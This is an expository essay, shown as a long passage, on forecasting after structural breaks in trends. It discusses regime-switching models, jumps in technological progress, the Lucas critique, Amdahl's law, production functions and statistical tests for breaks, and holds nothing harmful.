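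The same test would have led a forecaster in 2008 to keep the old data on solar prices and avoid the bad forecast that came from using only the flat years since 2004. The apparent change in slope, from a fall of about 8 percent a year to none, was only about one standard error, with four new yearly changes to compare with 23 old ones.

### Weighting and averaging

A forecaster can also keep the old data but give it less weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, weight each observation to minimize the expected squared error. For a single break, this amounts to combining the full-sample forecast with the post-break forecast. Boot and Pick show that the full-sample forecast gets a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the square of the break's size in standard errors, and the post-break forecast gets the rest. A break of one standard error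 gives each forecast half the weight, and a break of three gives the full-sample forecast a tenth. The last column of the table uses this rule.

In practice, much of the theoretical gain disappears because both the date and the size of the break are uncertain. Pesaran and Timmermann tested a method that estimates both and uses the estimates to calculate the ideal window. It generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. They also tried two methods that require no break date. Cross-validation sets aside the most recent observations, forecasts them from windows with different starting dates, and picks the window that forecast them best. Pooling makes a forecast from every possible window and averages the results.

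Their simulations compare these methods with using the full sample. In one set, a break after 75 of 100 observations changed how strongly one variable affected another. When the effect grew by half, pooling reduced the squared forecast error by 21 percent, while using only the data after the estimated break reduced it by 14 percent. When the effect doubled, pooling reduced the error by 44 percent and using only the later data reduced it by 60 percent. With no break, the two methods increased the error by only 3 and 2 percent. Pooling is therefore a sensible choice for a forecaster who suspects a modest break, while a large break justifies using only the data after it.

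Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting methods on 60 real economic series and found that none was consistently best. Elaborate models of the breaks mattered in many cases, but in many others a simple rolling window, which uses a fixed number of the latest observations, did well.

### How long the new trend will last

All these methods repair a forecast after a break has happened, and none can predict how long the repair will last. Castle, Doornik and Hendry acknowledge this about their own. In the inflation study, the first two new trends each lasted about six months and the third about eighteen. They also found ten earlier breaks in just over eleven years of data, which suggests that short-lived trends were normal for this series even in calmer times.

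A good fit after the break does not identify the cause either. *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2025), an earlier version of the study, offers several explanations for why the long forecast made in 2022 was accurate. Higher interest rates may have had little effect on inflation, or they may have slowed it just enough to match the forecast. Global energy prices may have driven the surge and then its end. These explanations imply different paths for inflation if interest rates or energy prices change again, but the forecast is the same under all of them.

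The defense of restarting is that no method based on past prices could have foreseen the invasion of Ukraine, and that a forecaster who corrects quickly loses two months instead of two years. This works well when data arrive monthly and the forecast is easy to revise. It is weaker for a technology with one observation a year, where two large errors take two years to collect, and weaker still for an investment that depends on growth over the next two decades. In the laboratory's steeper case, a forecaster who restarted would measure the new growth rate correctly but would find no sign of the later slowdown in the output record, because the date of the slowdown depends on how much sequencing capacity is still idle.

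## The case for building breaks into the forecast beforehand

The British price series broke about ten times in eleven years before 2021. At that rate, a forecast for two years ahead has only about a one-in-six chance of avoiding another break. The third view treats such a history as useful data. If breaks recur, a forecaster can estimate their frequency and size and include both in the forecast before the next one happens. This often moves the central forecast only a little but makes the range around it much wider.

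Building breaks into the forecast beforehand is less ambitious than forecasting a particular break, because a forecaster who only wants a realistic range doesn't need to know the break's date. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set out six conditions for forecasting a break. These include that the break has causes that come before it, that information about those causes is available in time, and that the forecasting model includes that information. They admitted that they had no clear-cut economic example of anyone meeting all six.

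### Switching between known regimes

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a model of an economy that moves at random between a few regimes. When he applied it to American output, he estimated that output grew by about 1.2 percent a quarter in one regime and shrank by about 0.4 percent a quarter in the other. These regimes correspond roughly to expansions and recessions. Forecasters can't observe the regime directly, so they have to infer it from the growth figures. Economists call this a Markov-switching model because the chances of each regime next period, known as transition probabilities, depend only on the current regime. Researchers have also used such models to study American productivity, whose growth has sped up and slowed down several times.

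Suppose growth averages 2 percent a year in a slow regime and 4 percent in a fast one, and varies randomly around each average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each year the current regime has a 95 percent chance of continuing, so a regime lasts twenty years on average. The forecaster is sure that last year belonged to the slow regime, so there is a 5 percent chance that this year belongs to the fast one.

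Updating takes two steps a year. The forecaster first allows for a switch:

q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

Here p is last year's probability of the fast regime and q is the probability before the new growth figure comes in. The forecaster then compares how likely the new figure is under each regime. In this example, growth of y percent multiplies the odds of the fast regime by e^((y − 3)/2). Growth of 4 percent multiplies them by 1.65, and growth of 3 percent leaves them unchanged.

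| Reading of 4 percent | Chance of fast regime before it | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 8% |
| Second | 12% | 19% |
| Third | 22% | 31% |
| Fourth | 33% | 45% |
| Fifth | 46% | 58% |

After three years of growth at exactly the fast rate, the slow regime is still more than twice as likely as the fast one. A single reading of 8 percent would have raised the probability of the fast regime from 5 to 39 percent, more than the three years combined.

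The 5 percent starting point assumes that nothing special happened this year. A forecaster who has just watched a constraint disappear might put the chance of a switch at 50 percent for that one year. The same three readings then give probabilities of a switch of 62, 72 and 79 percent. The growth figures are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how likely the forecaster thought a switch was once the constraint was gone.

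Some versions of the model let the transition probabilities vary with another variable, such as the level of interest rates. In *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities*, Modée, Li and colleagues (2026) found that getting this relationship wrong did little harm to forecasts one period ahead but distorted the estimated probabilities of the regimes. The same happens in the example. After the third reading, the forecaster who started at 5 percent predicts 2.7 percent for the following year and the one who started at 50 predicts 3.5 percent, a gap of less than half the usual yearly variation.

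### Regimes nobody has seen

If removing a constraint raises growth to 8 percent, this model soon assigns nearly all the probability to the fast regime and keeps forecasting just under 4 percent, because it has no faster regime. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, replace the fixed list of regimes with a distribution from which each new regime draws its parameters. They estimate the center and spread of that distribution from past regimes. The next regime will probably resemble past ones if those were similar, but it could be very different if they varied widely.

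The forecast comes from simulating many futures. In each one, the current regime may end in any period, with a probability estimated from how long past regimes lasted. When it ends, the computer draws new parameters from a distribution and continues the series with them. The average of the simulated futures gives the central forecast, and their spread gives the range. The method also allows for uncertainty about the distribution, which is large when there have been only a few breaks.

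The table shows this effect in the growth example, for a forecaster who knows that the economy is in the slow regime today. The figures are standard deviations of total growth, in percentage points. In the last column, the average growth of each new regime is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Years ahead | No further breaks | Switching between 2 and 4 percent | New regimes drawn from a distribution |
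|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 22.2 |

Allowing for breaks hardly changes a forecast one year ahead, but ignoring them twenty years ahead makes the range less than half as wide as it should be, if the assumed distribution is right. Allowing for breaks also raises the expected total from 40 points to 52 with switching, or to 48 with new regimes.

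There are two natural choices for the center of the distribution. Pesaran and colleagues use the average of all past regimes, so the next regime is as likely to resemble the 1950s as the recent past. Bauwens and colleagues explain that Gary Koop and Simon Potter instead center each draw on the regime that has just ended. This suits a technology whose growth has kept speeding up, because it does not pull the forecast back towards an old average. But successive changes then accumulate, which makes the long-range forecast very wide.

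*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, which is the time since the last break. The forecaster assigns a probability to every possible run length and chooses a hazard function, which is the probability that a run of a given age will end. When a new observation arrives, the probability of each run length rises or falls according to how well the data since that break predicted the observation. Each run then either grows by one period or ends, and the run length returns to zero if it ends. The forecast is an average over all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a single estimation window.

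Forecasts become less certain immediately after a break, when the new regime has produced little data. Under the distribution in the table, the next year's growth has a standard deviation of 2.8 points with no readings since the break, 2.2 after three readings and 2.05 after twenty. The difference is small for a one-year forecast, but after three readings the average growth rate is still uncertain by 1 point a year, which adds up to 20 points over twenty years, more than double the effect of ordinary yearly variation. A long-range forecast also has to simulate further breaks, which would add to this uncertainty.

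Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a well-drilling log, daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of deadly coal mine explosions over more than a century. In the drilling data, the estimated breaks matched the visible jumps between rock layers. They did not compare the method's forecasts with those of other methods. They also fixed the distribution of new regimes in advance, whereas Pesaran and colleagues estimate it from past breaks.

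### Forecast comparisons

Pesaran and colleagues tested their model on the three-month US Treasury bill rate. They found six breaks in monthly data from 1947 to 1997 and forecast the next sixty months. The variance of the monthly shocks was about 65 times as large in the regime from October 1979 to October 1982 as in the last regime, which began in 1989.

The forecast that allowed for new breaks had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points. The error was 1.58 for the forecast that assumed the last regime would continue, and about 2 for methods that ignored the breaks, such as fitting the whole sample or only the last five years. Allowing for new breaks also improved the forecast ranges. The actual rate should fall outside a 90 percent range one time in ten. It did so in 18 percent of months for the forecast that allowed for new breaks and in 35 percent for the forecast that assumed none.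 In the last two years, after rates had dropped sharply, it did so in zero percent of months for the forecast that allowed for new breaks and 67 percent for the other.

These are good results, but they are closer to one successful forecast than to sixty independent ones. All sixty start from December 1997 and cover the same stretch of one interest rate's history, which probably included one new break, around the end of 2000.

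Bauwens and colleagues made a much broader comparison, covering 39 quarterly and 21 monthly American series, with less encouraging results. For each series, they compared the best of several break models with the best of several simple ones. The break model's central forecasts were more accurate in 85 percent of the quarterly series one quarter ahead and in two thirds of the monthly series. Most of the differences in accuracy were below 5 percent, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the break models, because the best one was chosen from a larger set.

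Bauwens and colleagues then scored the whole range of each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The simple models scored better in about 80 percent of the quarterly series and nearly all of the monthly ones, though again the average difference was not significant. This is a problem for the third view, because better ranges are supposed to be its main benefit. A model that keeps allowing for new breaks scores worse in periods without any because its ranges are too wide.

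The result has two limitations. The longest horizon was one year, but an allowance for future breaks matters most much further ahead, as the growth example shows. Bauwens and colleagues also applied the same loose assumptions to every series, although they recommend designing break models case by case. Still, the favorable evidence at long horizons comes mainly from the bill rate, and nobody can collect many independent twenty-year forecasts of a technology.

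### Jumps in other technologies

Six breaks in fifty years of monthly data is a small sample for estimating a distribution, and many technologies have had fewer. A forecaster can enlarge the sample with breaks from other series. The research group AI Impacts assembled the best-known collection to learn how likely sudden progress in AI might be. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the findings.

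The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year, last stood at 600, and reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged it clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend.

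A search of 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Fourteen of these were large and robust, and they came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new type of superconductor in 1987. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 2 percent over twenty years, yet these jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend.

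Grace also counted sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that the record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

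It needs checking because the count shows that a change of growth rate usually comes with a jump, while a forecaster who has just seen a jump wants to know how often a change of growth rate follows. The collection contains 88 jumps, so the 14 trends show only that at least 16 percent of jumps came with such a change. Some of the overlap also comes from the method. The researchers generally waited for a third point before accepting a new, faster trend. Until then, they compared the early points with the old, slower rate and could record them as jumps.

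Some of the most dramatic jumps were followed by long periods with no new record, so a forecaster who extrapolated from them would have been wrong for decades or longer. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from 13 meters to 146.5 within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a larger one.

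### Dramatic cases and the choice of comparison

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress from acquaintances, online questions and a public bounty, and it looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Its researchers therefore describe the frequency of jumps they found as a loose upper limit for technology in general. This selection is a bigger problem for forecasters who want to know how often removing a constraint leads to a jump. They need a list of removed constraints, including those whose removal changed nothing, and a list that starts from jumps omits most of those cases.

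A few cases without a sudden change in the trend were included because people had expected one. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but American deaths from the disease did not drop suddenly when it arrived, and they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. An earlier drug, unpleasant but effective, had already caused deaths to fall steeply.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes them look larger in slow trends. When the invented laboratory's output tripled overnight, the jump equaled only six years of progress at its old rate of 20 percent a year. That is below the ten-year minimum, so the researchers would not have recorded it. In a trend growing 1 percent a year, the same tripling would have counted as 110 years. So the rarity of large jumps does not guarantee that a fast-growing technology will stay near its trend line.

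The estimated probability of a jump also depends on the comparison group. When AI Impacts sorted its trends by type, 11 of 16 product features, such as the size of ships, had at least one large jump, while none of the six measures of how well a product did its main job had one. Someone forecasting a new technology could defend using either group, and would get a very different probability from each. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. More data will not solve it, because the disagreement is about which data are relevant.

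In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of world economic growth into three modes, or long periods with a roughly constant growth rate. World output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and under industry the doubling time is heading towards 6.3 years. Growth sped up by a factor of 246 at the first change and 144 at the second. Another change of similar size would produce an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson said the pattern only weakly suggests such a change within the next century.

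The evidence is weak because there are only two transitions. If the logarithms of the two factors by which the growth rate changed are a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95 percent range for a third transition runs from about half the old growth rate to more than 60,000 times it. The similarity of the two factors offers little reassurance, because two numbers are often similar by chance.

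Even the count of two depends on the curve fitted. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that world output over the last 10,000 years also fits a single hyperbola. On a hyperbola, the growth rate itself rises steadily as the economy gets bigger, so the rise of industry continues the earlier pattern instead of breaking from it. AI Impacts had the same difficulty with ships. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the warships better.

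In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong proposed a way to make such choices less arbitrary. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar each one is to the case at hand, and notes which of the possible outcomes each past case led to. An administrator then applies a fixed rule to these ratings to produce the forecast, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case. This prevents experts from settling on a conclusion and then picking the analogy that supports it.

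Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, such as labor disputes, whose outcomes the experts did not know. Experts using their own judgment chose the right outcome 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies they were right 46 percent of the time, or 60 percent if they had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. To forecast a trend after a constraint is removed, experts could rate the similarity of past cases in which a constraint was removed and record whether the trend jumped, steepened, flattened or carried on. But choosing among a few outcomes of a dispute is easier than estimating a growth rate, and experts are as likely as anyone to remember the dramatic cases first.

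Both the rates and the analogies leave out what the forecaster may know about the particular case. At a rate of 0.1 percent a year, a large jump in the speed of weapons crossing the Atlantic would have seemed very unlikely in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. Grace argues that someone watching rockets improve could plausibly have forecast it. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The fastest aircraft that could make the crossing flew at a few hundred knots, so the speed record was bound to jump as soon as rockets had the range.

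## The case for modelling the mechanism

Anyone who understood rockets could have forecast the jump in transatlantic speed without a list of past jumps. According to the fourth view, which generalizes from such cases, past values of a series reflect the old cause, so only a model of the new cause can predict what follows the change.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), used this argument against the large models that governments relied on to compare policies. Those models have the form

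next year's economy = F(y, x, θ)

where y is the current state of the economy, x is what the government controls, such as tax rates, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed x and kept θ. But θ describes how people behave, and their behavior depends on what they expect x to do. A new rule for setting x changes those expectations and therefore θ, so a relationship that has held for decades can fail when the rule changes.

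One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Economists had calculated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms buy machinery sooner.

Lucas's figures are 14 percent a year for the cost of capital and 15 percent for wear. At those rates, a firm that buys a $100 machine without a credit spends $114, including the cost of capital, and has a machine worth $85 a year later, so the year's use costs $29. A permanent 10 percent credit lowers both the purchase price and the later value by a tenth, which saves the firm $2.90.

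Suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average. In a year with the credit, the firm spends $102.60 on a machine. A year later the used machine is worth $85 because new machines are back at full price, so a year's use costs $17.60. In a year without the credit, a year's use costs $30.70 because a new credit might soon lower the machine's value. The difference is $13.10, or 4.5 times the effect of the permanent credit, and the demand for machines responds in proportion. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms take more than a year to adjust.

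Removing a constraint can change behavior in a similar way. In the invented laboratory, analysis capacity grew 10 percent a year while two thirds of it was idle. Once analysis limits output, managers have good reason to hire analysts faster. A forecaster who measured both capacities correctly could still be wrong about how fast analysis capacity will grow.

Lucas limited his argument. He thought that economists could predict how people would respond to a new rule only if people understood it, and that no model could predict the effects of improvised, unannounced policies. He also thought that a random walk was probably a good description of shifts due to technological change, which is close to how Farmer and Lafond treat technology costs. The critique is therefore strongest for trends that depend on expectations, and weaker for trends such as the cost of solar panels.

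### How much of the relief reaches the output

A model of the mechanism also has to predict how much faster the whole process becomes when one part speeds up. Suppose a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same. A job that took one day now takes (1 − s) + s/k days, so the total gain is

gain = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If 80 percent of a one-day job becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 days, a gain of about 3.6 times. The unimproved fifth now takes up 71 percent of the time. Another tenfold improvement in the same steps raises the total gain only to 4.8 times, and no further improvement in those steps can raise it above 5.

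Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl made the argument in words in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), to challenge the idea that many processors working together were the future of computing. He estimated that 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed organized data, which had to happen in sequence. Special-purpose machines might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. That limited the gain from extra processors to between five and seven times.

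In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results that seemed to contradict the formula. Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. With 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work done in sequence, Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200 times, but the actual speedups were 1,016 to 1,021 times.

The formula assumes a job of fixed size. Engineers with a faster machine usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, and the processors can share nearly all the added work. If a share u of the running time on N processors is sequential, the machine does N − (N − 1)u times as much work as one processor would in the same time. For 1,024 processors and a sequential share of 0.4 percent, that is about 1,020 times as much.

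The formula to use depends on what the forecaster is counting. Amdahl's gives the limit on how much sooner a given job can finish, while Gustafson's shows how much more work fits into the same time. In the laboratory, staff could use the idle sequencing machines to read every genome several times, which would increase the amount of DNA read but not the number of genomes analysed.

### Three production functions

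The speed-up formula assumes that time saved on one step can go to the others. The laboratory's sequencing machines can't analyse data, so its output was the minimum of two capacities. Economists describe such differences with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. For equipment K and labor L, three common forms are

fixed proportions: Y = min(K, L)

Cobb-Douglas: Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5

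constant elasticity of substitution: Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

The third form is a version of the softer rule used earlier for the laboratory. It becomes Cobb-Douglas as the elasticity of substitution σ approaches one. In the table, K, L and Y all start at 1, and only labor is increased.

| σ | Output with 9 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor | Labor's share of income at 9 times |
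|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 10% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 30 | no limit | 75% |

When σ is 0.5, output equals what the speed-up formula gives for improving half of the work. With Cobb-Douglas production, nine times the labor triples output, and more labor always raises it further.

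The forms are hard to tell apart when changes are small. One percent more labor raises output by about 0.5 percent in every row except the first. If the inputs grew roughly in step before the constraint was removed, all the forms fit the old data about equally well, even though their predictions for a hundredfold increase in labor range from no gain to thirty times the output.

The last column suggests a better test, which is to track the income share of an input that has already become plentiful. If σ is below one, the input's price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks. If σ equals one (Cobb-Douglas), the share stays constant, and if σ is above one, it rises. Jones and Tonetti apply this test to computers, whose share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent while computing power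 kept growing enormously. The fall points to a σ below one. But the same test in 2000 would have pointed to a σ above one, perhaps because firms were still finding new uses for computers.

Capital and labor as a whole also appear to be complements, with most estimates of σ between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard these as upper limits for the σ between individual tasks, because firms can also move tasks from people to machines. In their model, most of the benefit comes from these transfers. They estimate that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, US business productivity would have grown 87 percent less through 2023. That estimate is uncertain, since they measured the spread of automation by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If it is roughly right, the gain from a cheap input depends mainly on whether it can take over work from scarce inputs. Jones expects the largest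 economic gains from AI to come late for the same reason.

### When relief changes the level and when it changes the slope

A production function gives the size of the jump, but the later slope depends on how fast the inputs grow. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a simple model in which research produces the growth:

growth rate of A = R^λ/A^β

A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. With β above zero, each percentage gain takes more research than the last.

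For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the second at β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

long-run growth of A = λ × (growth rate of R)/β

The number of researchers enters this result only through its growth rate. Doubling R once leaves long-run growth unchanged and eventually raises the level of technology by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Removing a constraint so that every researcher can do twice as much has the same effect. For the trend to stay steeper, research input must keep growing at a higher rate than before.

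The table compares the two cases. In one, research input doubles overnight and then grows at its old rate of 3 percent a year. In the other, its growth rate rises permanently to 6 percent. Both use Jones's rough β of 3 for the American economy and a λ of 1, so technology grows 1 percent a year before the change. The gains are relative to the old path.

| Years after the change | Growth after doubling | Gain in level | Growth with faster-growing research | Gain in level |
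|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 1.9% | 33% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% | 2.0% | 116% |

The one-time doubling looks like a steeper trend at first. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years, and the level of technology ends up 26 percent higher. The lasting acceleration starts so slowly that ordinary noise could hide it for years. After about 16 years, technology grows 1.45 percent a year in both cases. The surest way to tell which will speed up is to look at the research input.

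Transistor density grew by a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period, doubling it took 18 times as much research as at the start. Jones infers a β of about 0.2, so ideas became harder to find much more slowly for chips than for the economy as a whole. Still, the model implies that if research effort had stopped growing, growth in density would have fallen to about 21 percent after ten years and 15 percent after twenty. Moore's law continued to hold as many constraints were removed, partly because chipmakers kept adding researchers, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes they will keep doing so.

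A series of one-time increases can also produce a steady trend. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) attributes more than 80 percent of the growth in American output per person between 1950 and 1993 to such increases. The share of adults who had finished high school rose from less than a quarter in 1940 to more than 80 percent in 1993, and the share of workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. Each increase raised growth for a while, and they followed one another closely enough to keep the growth rate stable.

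Neither share can exceed 100 percent, so the model predicts an eventual slowdown that a fitted line would miss. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. In the later paper, Jones explains that the data give a single number, the contribution of new ideas to growth, from which he has to infer both the growth of research intensity and the benefit from a given increase in research. He assumes a value for the benefit.

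### Causal forces

Many forecasters lack the data for a model like this. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) proposes a simpler way to use knowledge of causes, where forecasters judge only which way the causes push the series.

They distinguish five kinds of force. Growth forces push a series up whatever its recent trend, as when a company promotes a product in a healthy market, and decay forces push it down, as with manufacturing costs. Supporting forces reinforce the current direction, while opposing forces resist it. Inventories face opposing forces because large stocks are expensive and small ones disappoint customers. Regressing forces pull a series towards an average, such as a baseball player's lifetime batting average.

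The main rule is to ignore a trend that runs against the causal forces and to forecast the latest value instead. If a product's cost has risen for three years but the causal forces are pushing it down, the forecaster predicts the latest cost rather than a further rise.

Armstrong and Collopy tested the rule on 126 annual economic and demographic series from a forecasting competition. They compared Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends the recent trend, with a forecast of no change. In the 84 series whose trend agreed with the forces, Holt's errors were about half as large as those of the no-change forecast. In the 20 series whose trend opposed the forces, the no-change forecast's typical error was lower than Holt's, by 18 percent one year ahead and 40 percent six years ahead.

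The rule also reduced errors across four other data sets, by 17 percent at short range and 43 percent at long range. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost three quarters of the short-range forecasts concerned the number of US Navy personnel, where Armstrong and Collopy counted every trend as contrary without examining each one. They also classified the forces themselves after the outcomes had happened, so hindsight may have improved the results. Only about a fifth of trends in economic series were contrary, so the average improvement across all forecasts was less than 4 percent at short range and almost 9 percent six years ahead.

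Knowing the forces helped only when they were clear. Armstrong and Collopy ran their earlier system, a set of 99 rules for combining several extrapolations, with and without information about the forces. Where the forces were clear, the information reduced the typical six-year error by 14 percent. Where they disagreed or were unsure about the forces, it made the forecasts slightly worse, though not significantly so in statistical terms. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy report in *Rule-Based Forecasting* that the system's errors were a third lower than those of an equal-weights average under ideal conditions, which include good knowledge of the subject, a strong trend and a long horizon. Without those conditions, using the system made no difference to accuracy.

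A forecaster can use the rule to decide when to distrust a trend, but it is little help in predicting what will replace that trend. For solar panels in 2008, a forecast of no change would have been about as wrong as the one based only on the flat years of the silicon shortage.

Splitting a series into parts that each respond to a single force comes closer to a real model. Armstrong and Collopy suggest forecasting French inventories as national output multiplied by the ratio of inventories to output, because growth forces act on output and opposing forces act on the ratio. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong (2005) reports that this method reduced the typical error by more than half in nine series that fully or partly met the conditions for it, but had little effect in three that did not.

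### The record of structural models

The main objection to the fourth view is that structural models, which try to represent causes, often forecast worse than simple methods. Lucas acknowledged that methods that give little weight to old data and adjust to recent errors did well over short horizons, even against fairly sophisticated models with fixed parameters. Simple methods also did well in two other cases: smoothed forecasts of British productivity beat the official ones at longer horizons, and time trends predicted technology costs only slightly worse than experience curves did.

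One reason is that a structural forecast needs forecasts of its inputs. Armstrong and Collopy point out that the forecaster may not know which causes matter, may lack data on them, and may find them harder to predict than the series itself. Errors in the inputs can cancel the benefit of a correct model. Suppose the laboratory's forecaster knows that output is the minimum of two capacities, but believes that the analysts can handle 600 genomes a week when they can handle only 300. Five years after the constraint is removed, the forecast is 966 and actual output is 483. Extending the old trend line gives 249, which misses by about half as much and requires no knowledge of the laboratory.

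Lucas argued that a model meant to predict the effects of a new rule should not be judged by its accuracy over the next few quarters. A simple method can follow a series closely because it adjusts after every error, but on the day the rule changes it has no errors under the new rule to adjust to. Comparisons that average over many dates favor such methods because the mechanism stays the same on most of them.

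Lucas's argument is a good reason to distrust the simple method after a change, but it doesn't show that the structural model will do better. He compared the logic of the two approaches and did not test their accuracy after real policy changes. His tax example also depends on knowing how long firms expect the credit to last, and he thought this might be impossible to work out for the actual American credit of 1962 because the policy was new.

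A forecaster can use part of a mechanism without knowing all of it. If a fifth of the work is certain to stay as slow as before, the whole job can't finish more than five times faster, however fast the new machines are. Calculating that limit requires measuring only the share of the work that stays slow, without estimating k.

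## How soon a break can be told from noise

Forecasters need to know when a trend has changed, whether they plan to restart from new data or keep the old trend until it no longer holds. The most closely studied example is American labor productivity, or output per hour of work. It grew 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996, 2.9 percent for the next ten years and 1.6 percent for the fifteen years to 2022, according to *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2025). Each of these changes was hard to recognize while it was happening, though they are easy to see now.

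### Testing for a break

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. It requires the forecaster to name the date of the suspected break, then fit one line to all the data and separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better than chance would explain. The test statistic is

F = ((S₀ − S₁)/k) / (S₁/(N − p))

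S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ is the sum around the two lines. N is the number of observations, k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and p is the total number of coefficients in the two-line model.

Suppose growth averaged 2 percent a year for twenty years and then 5 percent for four, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each period. The average shifted by 2.74 standard errors. For a shift in an average, F is the square of that number, or 7.5. Without a break, F would exceed 4.3 only 5 percent of the time, so a forecaster who named the break date in advance would conclude that growth had changed.

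A forecaster who picked the date by looking at a graph cannot use that threshold, because one of the many possible dates will often look like a break by chance. Richard Quandt suggested calculating F for every date and taking the largest value. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large this maximum tends to be when nothing has changed. In a long series, the 5 percent threshold for one coefficient rises from 3.8 to 8.7, so an F of 7.5 is no longer enough. The 1 percent threshold rises from 6.6 to 12.2, the value Hansen (2012) uses in *Structural Breaks*. Someone who searched for the best date but kept the 3.8 threshold would find a break in about a third of series that have none.

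Even the higher threshold can be too low. Hansen ran the search on a forecasting model of American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. By Andrews's calculations, a statistic as large as the one Hansen found would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Hansen then simulated many series with no break, using the real explanatory variables, and nearly 11 percent of them gave a statistic at least as large.

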